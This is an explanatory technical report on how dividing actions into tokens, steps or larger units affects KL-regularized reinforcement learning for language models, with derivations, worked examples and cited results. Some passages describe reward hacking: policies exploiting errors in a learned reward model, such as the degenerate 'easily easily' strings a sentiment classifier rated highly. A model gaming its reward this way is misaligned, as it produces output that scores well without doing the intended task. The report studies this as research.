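# How Splitting Actions into Tokens, Steps or Larger Units Affects What KL-Regularized Policies Learn

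## What is a KL-regularized policy, and what are its actions?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the field as a framework for making a sequence of decisions whose consequences arrive late. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the policy is the model itself, since it assigns probabilities to continuations.

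A KL-regularized policy is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy. For a language model, the reference policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

An essay or a day's work by an AI agent can be divided into actions of different sizes, such as words, sentences, commands or whole phases of a job. This report is about whether the choice of division changes what a KL-regularized policy learns, and in particular whether the KL penalty discourages good plans that take many steps.

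### Measuring divergence in nats

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives the usual answer 90% of the time and the unusual one 10% of the time, and training moves the policy to an even split. To find the KL divergence, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old for each answer, then average the two logarithms using the new probabilities. The unusual answer contributes ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and the usual one ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, so the average is 0.51. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. In general, writing π for the trained policy and ref for the reference,

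KL(π ‖ ref) = sum over all outputs y of π(y) × ln( π(y) / ref(y) )

A policy that always gave the usual answer would have a divergence of 0.11 nats, while one that always gave the unusual answer would have a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. The latter would grow by another 2.30 nats each time the unusual answer became ten times rarer under the reference. If the reference assigns an output zero probability, any policy that sometimes produces it has infinite divergence.

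The average is over the trained policy's outputs, so an output that the policy no longer produces adds nothing to the sum. Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, that the penalty is large when the trained policy puts substantial probability on outputs that the reference rarely produces.

### The objective and its solution

Training looks for the policy that maximizes

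expected reward − beta × KL(π ‖ ref)

Beta is the penalty coefficient, the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. The best policy has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Treat the probability of each output as a separate unknown, require that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative for each output y to zero:

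r(y) − beta × ( ln(π(y)/ref(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Here r(y) is the reward of output y, and λ is a constant, the same for every output, that enforces the sum. Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln ref(y) + r(y)/beta + constant, and therefore

π(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y)/beta ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The recipe, then, is to multiply each output's reference probability by exp(reward/beta) and normalize.

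In the two-answer example, if the unusual answer has a reward of 1, the usual answer has a reward of 0, and beta is 0.5, the weights are 0.9 for the usual answer and 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for the unusual one. The best policy therefore gives the unusual answer 45% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.45 and its divergence is 0.41 nats, so its objective is 0.25. Staying with the reference would score 0.10, and always giving the unusual answer would score even less, at 1 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.15.

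The policy's behavior depends heavily on beta. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value in training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right, and describes a beta of 1 as a strong stress test. With a beta of 1, the probability of the unusual answer would rise only from 10% to 23%. With a beta of 0.04, the exponent is 25, and the policy would give the other answer about once in eight billion attempts.

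Two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference, whatever beta is. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior.

### Why training from human feedback adds the penalty

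In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which output people would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied this method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and subtracted a KL penalty from the learned reward. According to the paper, the penalty keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model learned to judge. On other kinds of text, a high score may only mean that the policy has found an error in the reward model. In tasks where people judged only style, the text stayed coherent and on topic because of the penalty.

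For 24-token continuations of a story, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted beta during training until the divergence settled at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerfulness. Ten nats over 24 tokens is a modest amount, about 0.4 nats per token. When they removed the penalty, the policy produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily", which a sentiment classifier scored as very positive. In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the policy from learning to write the kind of text that the human labelers had rated worst.

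Korbak and colleagues argue for a penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on any outputs tied for the top score. They consider this collapse a flaw because they think a language model should represent a range of good texts. Whether it is a flaw depends on how the model is used. Collapse does no harm when a task has a single best answer, and a developer who wants variety could reward it directly.

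The evidence that the penalty limits exploitation of the reward model is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the learned reward with a "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A KL penalty made that score level off sooner and did not improve it at any given distance, so its effect resembled stopping training early. The paper notes that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found the penalty more useful. Lowering beta on a schedule worked better than holding it fixed, and periodically resetting the reference to the current policy worked better still. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the policy in a region where the reward model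 is accurate.

### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert's chapter, most RLHF implementations still include a KL penalty towards a reference as of 2026. The penalty is less common in training with verifiable rewards, where a program that checks a sum, for example, is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some researchers now drop the penalty because they consider it needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Following recent practice, *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) writes down the standard objective and then sets beta to zero. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a large open-weight model, removes the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement".

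*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when beta is zero and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every policy that is always right scores the same. Any positive beta breaks the tie in favour of the policy that keeps the reference's relative odds among right answers.

Regularization has since returned in other forms as language models learned to use tools. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert says the new target is drift from the sampling policy, the copy of the model that generated the training data. That copy can differ from the one being updated because it is slightly out of date, or because the software that generates text and the software that computes updates produce different numerical results. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gap at each token and leaves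 a token out of the update when its probability has already moved too far in the direction the update would move it. *GLM-5* discards tokens whose probabilities in the two copies differ by more than a factor of two.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the method of Qi and colleagues, with beta set to zero, to train agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, reports in the lecture that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward.

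These newer limits bound the gap between the updated model and the copy that supplied its data, but not the total distance from the original model, because many small updates can add up. The exponential formula therefore does not describe where such training ends. The original model still has influence, because training starts from it and uses only outputs that the current policy samples. Lambert cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that, among policies that solve a new task, this kind of training tends to reach ones close to the starting point even without a penalty.

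### What counts as one action

Korbak and colleagues treat a whole text as one action with one probability. Qi and colleagues treat each token (a word or fragment of a word) as an action, taken in a situation that consists of the prompt and all earlier tokens. Both descriptions fit the same model, because the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a model that advises on a faulty server may reply "Read logs, then restart," and the reference policy gives this reply with probability 0.02. The table shows three ways to divide the reply into actions. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token. If a policy always acts this way, its KL divergence from the reference is the logarithm of one over the reference probability.

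| Division | Reference probability of each action | KL cost of each action (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action: the whole reply | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Two steps: "Read logs", "then restart" | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.61, 2.30 | 3.91 |
| Four words | 0.25, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.39, 0.22, 0.69, 1.61 | 3.91 |

A plan is a particular sequence of actions, whatever their units. An action factorization is a way of dividing behaviour into separately chosen actions. A plan's joint reference probability is the probability that the reference carries out the whole plan. It is 0.02 in every row of the table.

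An agent's attempt at a task can be split into tool calls or turns as well as tokens. A tool call is a command that the model sends to an outside program, and a turn is everything the model writes before the next result comes back. In the terminal tasks of Ivison and colleagues, one attempt can run to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls. The environment produces the results, so they are not actions, and *GLM-5* therefore leaves them out of the training loss for its agents.

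An action can also be a larger unit, such as a chunk or a skill. A chunk, or macro action, is several primitive actions that the policy chooses together, such as a robot's next ten motor commands. A skill is a reusable routine that runs until it finishes, such as "run the tests and repair the first failure". Actions and rewards need not use the same unit. For example, Ivison and colleagues compute the loss token by token but base the reward on a check of the whole attempt's outcome.

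### Why long plans look expensive

A plan of ten steps, each with probability 0.1 under the reference, has a joint reference probability of one in ten billion. A policy that always follows this plan has a KL divergence of 23 nats from the reference. At a beta of 1, the penalty is therefore 23 units of reward. At a beta of 0.04 it is still 0.92, nearly all of a reward of 1. If the plan earns that reward of 1 and everything else earns nothing, the exponential formula at a beta of 0.04 gives the plan 88% of the best policy's probability. With an eleventh step of the same kind, that share falls to 42%, and with a twelfth to 7%. Put this way, the penalty seems to limit how long a plan can be.

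*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) states a similar intuition as a lemma. The lemma covers training without an answer key, where an attempt is rewarded if it gives the final answer that most of the model's attempts agree on. Changing the reasoning incurs a penalty at many more tokens than changing only the answer does, so according to the lemma, training will favour changing only the answer.

The conclusion is plausible for that reward, which depends only on the answer. It is weaker as a general argument about length, because it counts the policy's departures from the reference but ignores how improbable each one is. Twenty tokens with reference probability 0.9 add a total of 2.1 nats to the KL divergence, while a single token with reference probability 0.001 adds 6.9. The lemma also compares a low-KL and a high-KL route to the same reward, so it does not address cases where only the long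 route is rewarded.

The KL divergence also depends on how tightly a policy fixes its wording. A policy that always produced one exact text of a thousand tokens, each with reference probability 0.8, would have a KL divergence of 223 nats from the reference. A policy that carries out a plan can instead spread its probability over the many texts that carry out the plan, in the proportions the reference gives them. Its KL divergence then depends on the combined probability of those texts under the reference.

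The ten-step plan is both long and improbable, and the intuition does not separate the two. A single action with a reference probability of one in ten billion would get the same 23-nat penalty. A short proof shows that, under certain conditions, dividing a plan into steps does not change the exact optimum. Real training can break those conditions in several ways, and it might then penalize a good plan for its number of steps as well as its improbability.

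## Does dividing a plan into steps change the best policy?

Dividing a plan into steps does not change the best policy if every way of dividing it gives the same joint reference probability and a few further conditions hold. The proof has two parts. First, KL divergences add up along a sequence, so the penalty on a whole output equals the expected sum of the penalties on its steps. Second, a policy that chooses one step at a time can match the best whole-output policy, provided that it considers the reward available from later steps when choosing early ones.

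### KL divergence adds up over steps

The policy and the reference each give an output the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so for an output y with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on,

ln( π(y) / ref(y) ) = sum over t of ln( π(y_t | s_t) / ref(y_t | s_t) )

Here s_t is the prefix at step t, meaning the prompt plus all the tokens before the t-th, and the vertical bar means "given".

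The KL divergence of the whole output is the average of the left side over the outputs that the policy writes. To average the right side, take one position and sort the outputs by their prefix there. Among outputs that share a prefix, the next token follows the policy's own probabilities. The average log ratio is then, by definition, the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token probabilities. Summing over positions gives the chain rule:

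KL(π ‖ ref) = expected sum over t of KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ ref(· | s_t) )

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on training small models to answer non-English questions from English evidence, proves the rule this way. According to the paper, outputs of different lengths cause no difficulty if the end-of-output marker counts as a token.

The same argument holds if we split the output into sentences or commands instead of tokens. A given policy's total penalty is the same whichever unit we use, and so is its reward, which depends only on the finished output. Since the choice of unit doesn't change any policy's score on the objective, it doesn't change which policy is best.

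The chain rule also explains why a policy need not incur a KL penalty for its exact wording. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) group an agent's outputs by the operation they trigger, such as a click on a particular button. The KL divergence over outputs then splits into a divergence over operations and an average divergence over the wordings of each operation. If all wordings of an operation have the same reward and the same consequences, the best policy uses them in the same proportions as the reference policy. The divergence over wordings is then zero, which leaves only the divergence over operations.

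### Choosing one step at a time

Working backwards from the last step gives the right probabilities for a policy that picks single tokens. The last step is a single choice with known rewards, so the exponential formula solves it. With the resulting probabilities, reward − beta × ln(π/ref) equals beta × ln Z for every action, where Z is the formula's normalizing constant. Therefore, the most the last step can yield, net of the penalty, is beta × ln Z, which is called the soft value of the prefix.

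One step earlier, each action leads to a prefix with a soft value of its own. That soft value takes the place of a reward, and the same formula applies again. Continuing back to the start gives the soft Bellman equation and the policy that goes with it:

V(s) = beta × ln( sum over actions a of ref(a | s) × exp( V(s+a) / beta ) )

π(a | s) = ref(a | s) × exp( ( V(s+a) − V(s) ) / beta )

V(s) is the soft value of prefix s, and V(s+a) is the soft value after adding action a. The soft value of a finished output is its reward. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) derive this form of the policy for language models in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, and Mu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique.

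To get the probability of a whole output, multiply the probabilities of its steps. Every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. What remains is

π(y) = ref(y) × exp( ( r(y) − V(start) ) / beta )

The probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, so exp(V(start)/beta) equals Z from the whole-output problem. The step-by-step policy is therefore the same as the whole-output solution. If some rewards come before the end, we add each one to the soft value that follows it. The intermediate soft values still cancel, leaving the total reward in the exponent.

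### A two-step example

Suppose a plan has two steps, and the reference policy takes each with probability 0.1. Taking both steps earns a reward of 4 beta, and any other behaviour earns nothing.

If the whole plan is one action, it has a reference probability of 0.01 and a weight of 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.546. All other actions together have a weight of 0.99, so the best policy follows the plan with probability 0.546/1.536 = 0.355.

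The step-by-step solution starts with the second step. If the policy has taken the first step, taking the second has a weight of 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46, and not taking it has a weight of 0.9. The best policy therefore takes the second step with probability 5.46/6.36 = 0.858, and the soft value before that choice is beta × ln 6.36 = 1.85 beta. At the first step, the weights are 0.1 × e^1.85 = 0.636 for taking it and 0.9 for not taking it, so the best policy takes it with probability 0.636/1.536 = 0.414. The probability of taking both steps is 0.414 × 0.858, which is again 0.355.

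The first step has no reward of its own, but its probability quadruples because of its soft value. This value is the expected reward from the second step, 3.43 beta, minus the penalty for making the second step more likely, 1.58 beta.

The penalty is also the same whether the plan is treated as one action or split into steps. The divergence is 0.337 nats at the first step and 1.584 nats at the second, but the policy reaches the second step only 41.4% of the time, so the expected sum is 0.337 + 0.414 × 1.584 = 0.993 nats, equal to the one-action figure.

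An uneven division changes the probabilities of the steps but not their product:

| Division | Reference probabilities | Best policy's probabilities | Best policy's probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Two equal steps | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.414, 0.858 | 0.355 |
| Two unequal steps | 0.5, 0.02 | 0.674, 0.527 | 0.355 |

The best policy scores 0.43 beta on the regularized objective, staying with the reference scores 0.04 beta, and always following the plan scores −0.61 beta. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that any policy falls short of the best one by beta times its KL divergence from the best one, measured over whole paths. Always following the plan has a divergence of ln(1/0.355) = 1.03 nats from the best policy, and its score is 1.03 beta lower. Dividing the plan into steps therefore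 changes neither the best policy nor how far any other policy falls short of it.

### The KL cost of a plan

A policy that always follows a plan with joint reference probability q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats from the reference policy. If everything else has zero reward, the best policy follows the plan more than half of the time when the plan's reward exceeds beta × ln((1 − q)/q). For an improbable plan, that threshold is almost exactly beta times the divergence. In the two-step example, the divergence is 4.61 nats and the threshold is 4.60 beta, so a reward of 4 beta leaves the plan's probability at 35.5%. A reward of 5 beta would raise it to 60%.

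The number of steps does not appear in the formula, so the best policy can follow a long plan more often than a short one. Suppose a plan of 1,000 tokens has three decision points, where the reference spreads its probability over several tokens and the choice changes the rest of the plan. The plan's token has a reference probability of 0.1 at each decision point and 0.999 at each of the other 997 positions. The negative log-probabilities add up to 6.9 nats for the decision points and 1.0 for the other tokens, or about 8 nats in total. The total for the ten-step plan from the previous section, with a probability of 0.1 per step, is 23 nats. At a reward of 12 beta, the best policy follows the 1,000-token plan 98% of the time and the ten-step plan about once in 61,000 attempts.

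Length still matters when the extra steps are uncertain. If the 997 routine tokens had a probability of 0.99 each, they would add 10 nats to the penalty instead of 1, more than the three decision points add. How much length adds to a real plan's penalty depends on how predictable its routine parts are. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining and the prompt together concentrate a model's probability on a few tokens at each step. This concentration and the freedom to vary the wording both make it more likely that the routine parts add little. In tasks that call for many unusual choices in a row, the penalty grows with every choice.

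If no reward is negative, the best policy multiplies a plan's reference probability by at most exp(total reward/beta). Liu notes that this limit applies to text generation, where each token extends the text. In the two-step example, the limit is a factor of 54.6 and the actual factor is 35.5. Dividing a plan into more steps raises the limit only if the added steps increase the total reward.

### The conditions

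The result depends on five conditions.

| Condition | How it can fail | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Every division gives the plan the same joint reference probability | The reference treats all available actions as equally likely, or one text has several spellings in tokens | *What if the reference treats every available action as equally likely?*; *When does tokenization matter?* |
| The penalty is the plain sum of the steps' divergences, without discounting or averaging, and each step answers for later ones | The training code averages over tokens, or counts only the divergence at the current token | *Does the training penalty charge a token for what comes after it?* |
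| The environment does not respond in the middle of a unit | A chunk of commands runs to its end without reacting to the first result | *Do macro actions, chunks and skills make long plans easier to learn?*; *How does an agent's tool interface change what it learns?* |
| The policy can give each step any probability, depending on all earlier steps | The policy chooses several parts at once and independently | *What if parts of a plan are chosen at the same time and independently?* |
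| Training finds the exact optimum | The method ignores soft values, or never samples the plan | *What is lost when each token is adjusted without looking ahead?*; *Does regularization keep training from finding good multi-step plans?* |

Discounting gives later terms less weight than earlier ones. Brown and colleagues state the equivalence between the token view and the whole-output view only for the case without discounting.

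Averaging the KL penalty over tokens is common in practice. When all outputs have the same length, this is the same as choosing a smaller beta, but when lengths vary, it changes the best policy. *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses the average because a summed penalty grows with the number of tokens and can favour short outputs. This reasoning fits a policy that diverges from the reference by a similar amount at every token. At the exact optimum under a summed penalty, however, two outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy, whatever their lengths, so the penalty does not disfavour an output for being long.

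The third condition concerns responses inside a unit. Random responses between units are compatible with the recursion, which then averages the soft value over the possible responses. They do prevent the cancellation that produced the whole-output formula, because a policy can raise the probability of its own actions but not of a lucky response. Liu points out that the simple limit of exp(total reward/beta) also fails in this setting.

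### Training on whole outputs and on tokens

Training might still go differently for different units even though the optimum is the same. REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method, samples an output and computes the gradient of its log probability, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make the output more likely. It then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. The log probability of the output is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so with the whole output as one action the update is

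R × ( sum over t of gradient of ln π(y_t | s_t) )

where R is the reward. With each token as an action, the method instead multiplies each token's gradient by the rewards that arrive from that token onward. If the only reward comes at the end, this amount is R for every token, and the two updates are identical for every sample. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, gives this derivation to correct his own earlier statement that token-level training has noisier gradients. The noise can grow with the square of the output's length in the worst case, he explains, but that growth comes from the length and not from the choice of unit.

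When rewards arrive along the way, the one-action and per-token updates agree on average, but the one-action update is noisier because it also credits each token with earlier rewards that the token could not have influenced. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for token-sized actions. If a checker scores each step of a solution separately, treating the solution as one action adds up the scores and loses the information about which step went wrong. The paper's training loss reduces to that of an earlier whole-response method when the number of actions is set to one. The advantage it describes is faster learning, and the optimum does not change because the total reward stays the same.

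A KL penalty has a term at every token, so it acts like a reward given at each token. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many implementations subtract the penalty from the reward before computing updates, while many implementations of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, give the whole output one score and add a separate penalty for each token to the loss.

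In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the one-action view. They regard the usual setup as a single choice among complete answers, because each step only appends text and the reward comes only at the end. In their analysis, GRPO then amounts to supervised training on the model's own outputs, which a checker has sorted into right and wrong. Supervised training of this kind performed about as well as GRPO on grade-school math problems and arithmetic puzzles.

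Samineni and colleagues list equal credit for all tokens among the simplifying assumptions that produce this result. Jang's derivation suggests a different reading, because the exact gradient gives every token equal credit when the reward comes only at the end. GRPO departs from that gradient by dividing each answer's credit by its length, a feature Samineni and colleagues also identify. A long wrong answer therefore receives a weaker correction per token than a short one, and they attribute the growth of answers during training partly to this.

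In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues directly compared methods that treat the whole output as one action with methods that treat each token as an action. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarize forum posts and to reply in dialogues, using a learned reward model and a KL penalty. The one-action methods were REINFORCE and RLOO, a variant that compares each output's reward with the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. The token-level methods were a plain policy gradient and proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard choice for RLHF. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the original one in the dataset.

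| Method | Unit | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Whole output | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | Whole output | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Plain policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

REINFORCE and the plain policy gradient, the closest comparison, differ by only 0.3 to 3 points. Even that gap may not come from the size of the actions, since the plain policy gradient also learned a separate baseline, an estimate of the expected reward that it subtracted from the actual reward. PPO did much worse, but it relies on a second network that predicts the return from unfinished outputs. When Ahmadian and colleagues made PPO depend more on these predictions, its reward fell. Biased predictions are therefore a likelier cause of its poor results than token-sized actions. RLOO's lead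 also has a separate source, its use of four samples per prompt.

Brown and colleagues returned to token-sized actions with a method built on the soft Bellman equation. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = beta × ln( π(a | s) / ref(a | s) ) + V(s)

The language model supplies the first term, and a small added network supplies V. KL-regularised Q-learning adjusts both until Q matches estimates of the return, so the policy improves without a separate policy-gradient objective. The resulting updates are provably equal to those of a modified PPO.

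In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model on the same two kinds of task, the method reached about the same reward as PPO at about the same KL divergence. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the method's outputs at every penalty coefficient tried, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task and the confidence intervals were wide.

Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest reward when PPO did not use predictions from unfinished outputs to estimate later returns, while Brown and colleagues found that moderate reliance on these predictions worked about best. These results differ on how to estimate the gradient or the return, and both are compatible with the same optimum. Both experiments also used short outputs for which the reward model gives every sample an informative score, so neither tests what happens when the reward depends on a plan that the reference policy almost never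 carries out.

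## What if the reference treats every available action as equally likely?

A uniform reference gives every currently available action the same probability, so a designer who changes the set of available actions also changes the reference and can change the best policy. The same token sequence may then have a different reference probability, whereas a pretrained language model gives it the same joint probability however we divide it into steps.

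Uniform references are common in reinforcement learning, though they usually go by another name. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, to keep the policy varied and to make it explore. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is the average of −ln π(a), and for n actions it runs from zero, when the policy always takes the same action, to ln n, when it takes all of them equally often. The KL divergence from the uniform policy is

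KL(π ‖ uniform) = sum over actions a of π(a) × ln( π(a) / (1/n) ) = ln n − entropy(π)

When the reference treats n available actions as equally likely, a bonus of beta × entropy differs from a penalty of beta × KL only by the constant beta × ln n. For a single choice, this constant has no effect on the best policy. Over several steps it can matter, because early choices determine which actions are available later. The entropy bonus can add as much as beta × ln n to the reward for reaching a step with n available actions, while the KL penalty adds nothing for reaching any step.

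The two objectives therefore have different references for whole behaviours. Under the KL version, the reference chooses uniformly at random among the actions available at each step. With the entropy bonus, the reference is uniform over complete paths, because the entropies of the steps add up to the entropy of the whole path.

### Adding the plan to the menu

If each step in the two-step example is a choice among ten equally likely options, there are 100 possible paths, and both versions give each path a reference probability of 0.01. The best policy still follows the plan 35.5% of the time.

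Suppose the first menu gains an eleventh option, a single action that carries out the whole plan. Under a KL penalty towards uniform, each option on that menu has a reference probability of 1/11. The new action has a weight of e⁴/11 = 4.96. The old first step has a weight of 6.36/11 = 0.58, where 6.36 reflects the soft value of the second menu, and the other nine options together have a weight of 9/11 = 0.82. The best policy takes the new action 78% of the time. It takes the old first step 9.1% of the time and completes the plan in 86% of those cases, which adds another 8%. The new action therefore raises the plan's total probability from 36% to 86%.

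The reward is the same and the agent can do nothing new, but the plan's joint reference probability rose from 0.01 to 1/11 + 1/110 = 0.1, so its KL penalty fell from 4.61 to 2.30 nats. With an entropy bonus, the learned policy's probability of the plan rises less. Two of the 101 complete paths now carry out the plan, and each gets 26%, for a total of 52%.

Suppose instead that the new action takes its probability from the plan's old 1%, for example by splitting it evenly so that each route gets 0.005. The routes' combined weight is still 0.01 × e⁴, so the plan's total probability stays at 35.5%. A designer who adds a learned macro action or skill to an agent's action set must also choose where its reference probability comes from.

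Other edits to the first menu also change the result. In the last row of the table, each useless option leads to a further menu of ten, as each original option does.

| First menu | Plan's probability, KL towards uniform | Plan's probability, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Whole plan added as an eleventh option | 85.8% | 52.4% |
| Plan's first step listed five times | 66.9% | 66.9% |
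| Ninety useless options added | 5.2% | 5.2% |

### Rescaling the bonus

Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) argue in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* that the strength of regularization should not depend on the number of actions. In their example, an agent may take a direct route or go on to a second menu of n options, and all n + 1 paths earn the same reward. With an entropy bonus, the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1% if the second menu has 99 options. With a KL penalty towards uniform at each menu, it would take the direct route half of the time, whatever n is.

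Their toy grid shows how an entropy bonus can stop an agent from finishing a task. The agent starts in one corner of an n-dimensional grid and must reach the opposite corner. Each action moves it up or down along one dimension, and each step before the goal carries a penalty of 1. With an entropy coefficient of 0.4, the time to finish becomes very large beyond six dimensions. Choosing uniformly among the 2n actions gives a bonus of 0.4 × ln(2n) per step, which is 0.99 in six dimensions and 1.06 in seven. From seven dimensions on, the bonus for moving at random is therefore larger than the penalty for not reaching the goal.

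The proposed remedy is to divide the regularizer by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest values over all policies at a given menu. For entropy and for KL towards uniform, the range at a menu of n options is ln n. After the division, the largest possible bonus is the same at every menu with at least two options. In the grid, this bonus is 0.4, which is less than the penalty for a step, so the agent has an incentive to finish. In the other example, the probability of the direct route becomes 1/3 for every n above one.

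On the DeepMind control suite, a set of simulated robots, the rescaled method did at least as well as the ordinary one at a fixed coefficient, and often better. Mohammadpour and his co-authors also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can adjust the coefficient to keep entropy above a target. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions. If a robot has one control that ranges from −0.005 to 0.005, the highest possible entropy is ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6, which is below the target of −1, so the algorithm raises the coefficient without limit and learning fails. A target set as a fraction of the available range avoids this. In a third test, where an agent builds drug-like molecules from fragments, rescaling gave a higher median reward than the ordinary entropy bonus, which had drawn the agent towards states with many available actions.

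Rescaling makes regularization strength comparable between menus, but the reference is still uniform within each menu. In the two-step example, if the entropy bonus is rescaled so that the plan again starts at 35.5%, adding the plan as an eleventh option raises its probability to 54%, slightly more than without rescaling.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on how a plan is divided into steps. Under an ordinary entropy bonus, one menu of 100 complete plans is equivalent to two menus of ten, because ln 100 = ln 10 + ln 10. Under the rescaled bonus, every menu has the same maximum bonus, so two menus have twice the maximum of one. If we merge the two menus into one without changing the overall coefficient, the effective coefficient halves and the plan's probability rises from 36% to 97%. Rescaling may still suit a designer who wants the same regularization for a menu of 5 actions and a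 menu of 50, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants the result to be independent of the division into steps.

### Several actions with the same effect

Rescaling does not account for actions that do the same thing. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) studies this problem in a grid of four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and has 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left. Its actions are up, down, left and n copies of "right". With 35 copies, an agent that picks uniformly among these actions moves right 92% of the time. As n grew, SAC stayed near its starting corner and failed to reach the goal.

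Baram and colleagues replace the entropy of actions with the entropy of the next state. The bonus for an action is then −ln of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state, so redundant actions count as one. To identify them, they train a small model to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. With this change, the agent reached the goal despite the redundant actions. In simulated robots, the change helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent, which suggests that redundant actions mainly harm exploration.

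In the two-step example, this correction would undo the effect of listing the first step five times, but not the effect of the eleventh option. The eleventh option leads directly to the completed plan, while the old first step leads to a second menu, so the two have different next states. The redundancy appears only at the end, when both routes reach the same plan.

### Counting the paths to an outcome

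Research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) deals with cases where different sequences of actions build the same object. A GFlowNet is a policy that builds an object, such as a molecule, piece by piece, and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) proved that an agent that treats every construction sequence as a separate outcome instead produces object x with probability proportional to n(x) × R(x), where R(x) is the reward and n(x) is the number of sequences that lead to x. Large molecules can be assembled in many more orders than small ones, so they become exponentially more likely. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) give the smallest case,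 a molecule that gets double weight because its two fragments can be added in either order.

With beta = 1, an entropy-regularized agent weights each route by the exponential of its total reward, so it needs a final reward of ln R(x) to sample x in proportion to R(x). *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) removes the bias by subtracting ln n(x) from that reward, where n(x) is the number of routes to x. The same correction works in the two-step example with an entropy bonus. After we add the eleventh option, two routes lead to the completed plan, so we subtract beta × ln 2 from its reward. Each route then has a weight of e⁴/2 = 27.3. Their combined weight is 54.6, against 99 for everything else, so the plan's probability returns to the original 35.5%.

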